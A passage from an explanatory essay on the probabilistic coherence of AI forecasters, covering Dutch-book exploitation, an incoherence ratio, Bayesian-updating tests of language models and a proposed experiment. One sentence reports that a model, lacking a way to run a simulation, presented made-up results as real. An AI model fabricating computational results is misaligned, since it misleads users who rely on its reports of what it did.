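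The rain tickets cancel, and the forecaster is left with 80 euros whatever the weather. The exploiter couldn't have made the trades larger, because Reason and colleagues require the forecaster to hold enough money to cover the most it might owe. After the first day's trades it has 80 euros, and the contracts could cost it up to 80. They prove that under this rule the largest share of its wealth that any book can take for certain is

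D/(1 + D),

which is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 in this example.

Reason and colleagues also define an incoherence ratio that can be estimated from a model's own predictions. They sample imaginary new data from the model, update the model on that data, record its new prediction, and repeat from the original model. The ratio is the squared distance between the present prediction and the average new one, divided by the average squared distance of the new predictions from their own average. In the rain example, the present prediction is 0.25 from the average new one, which gives 0.25² = 0.0625. The new predictions of 0.5 and 0.2 are each 0.15 from their average, which gives 0.15² = 0.0225, so the ratio is about 2.8. An exactly coherent model has a ratio of zero.

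They measured this ratio on statistical models and small neural networks, not on chatbots. The results weaken any general claim that accurate models are coherent. TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data, was the most accurate model on seven of eight data sets. Yet on all five classification data sets, its ratio was at least about ten times that of a generally less accurate approximation to Bayesian updating.

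Reason and colleagues tested whether incoherence affects decisions by using models to choose which data to collect next. One formula scores each option by the drop the model predicts in its own uncertainty. Another scores it by how much the new data and the quantity of interest reveal about each other. The two formulas give identical scores for a coherent model. For eight approximate models on 1,000 simulated problems, they led to different choices in 26% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model.

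The incoherence ratio tracked how far the formulas diverged, but not the loss from a changed decision, which depended mostly on the model's accuracy. For example, two of the neural-network methods had about the same ratio, but the formulas disagreed three times as often for one, and each disagreement caused it almost nine times as much loss. In a simpler test with linear regression, an incoherent model using the uncertainty formula collected worse data than random selection would have. With the other formula, the same model did nearly as well as exact Bayesian inference. A user can therefore sometimes avoid the loss from incoherence by changing the formula, without making the model coherent.

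Filbry and colleagues tested how well language models update probabilities. They invented classes of protein with known distributions of measurements, gave the models all the formulas, and asked for the probability of each class after an experiment. In one case the correct answer was 0.967 for one class and 0.033 for another. Gemma 4 answered 0.643 and 0.357 when it had to reply immediately, and gave the exact probabilities when it could reason first.

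Some problems were too hard for written calculation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but had no way to run one, and it reported made-up results. It gave 85% to a class whose correct probability was 26%. When Filbry and colleagues let it run code, it answered 27%. Extra computation helped greatly in these tests, but the tests compared the models' answers with correct Bayesian answers and didn't measure the gap D.

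### Scale and the missing experiment

The data don't show that larger or newer models are steadily more coherent. GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025, was the most coherent model in Andrews and Sarkar's study, ahead of newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But Andrews and Sarkar chose it as their main model because it had looked especially coherent in early trials. They also left every model on its provider's default reasoning setting, so the amount of computation per answer probably varied. In Dragonevskiy's tests, the profit between formats was lower at 3 billion parameters than at 1.5 billion, but rose again at 7 billion.

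None of these studies varied the exploiter's computation in a controlled way. The exploiter was usually a program that found the best book on a short list of events with known links, and even Andrews and Sarkar's largest case had only 256 possible outcomes. The closest to a limited exploiter is a small network that Dragonevskiy trained to divide its stakes between four genuine books and four false ones. The share it put on the genuine books rose from about 50% to 75%, but it only had to choose among books prepared for it.

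The missing experiment would vary the forecaster's and the exploiter's computation together. The forecaster would be a language model with a limit on how much text it can write to reason about each price. The exploiter could be the same model with a code tool and limits on how many prices it can request and how long it can search. Four budgets for each side would give 16 combinations, including some in which both budgets grow by the same factor.

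The claims would have to include books of many sizes, some on ordinary forecasts and others on puzzles like the ring of voters. The exploiter shouldn't know in advance which claims are linked. Some trials should repeat questions in separate conversations to measure how much profit comes from randomness alone, and others should show the forecaster its earlier prices. The researchers would also need to report Brier scores, so that a model couldn't do well by becoming certain of everything. Pricing 1,000 claims five times for each combination would take 80,000 queries, less than a quarter as many as Andrews and Sarkar made, although the largest reasoning budgets would make each query much more expensive.
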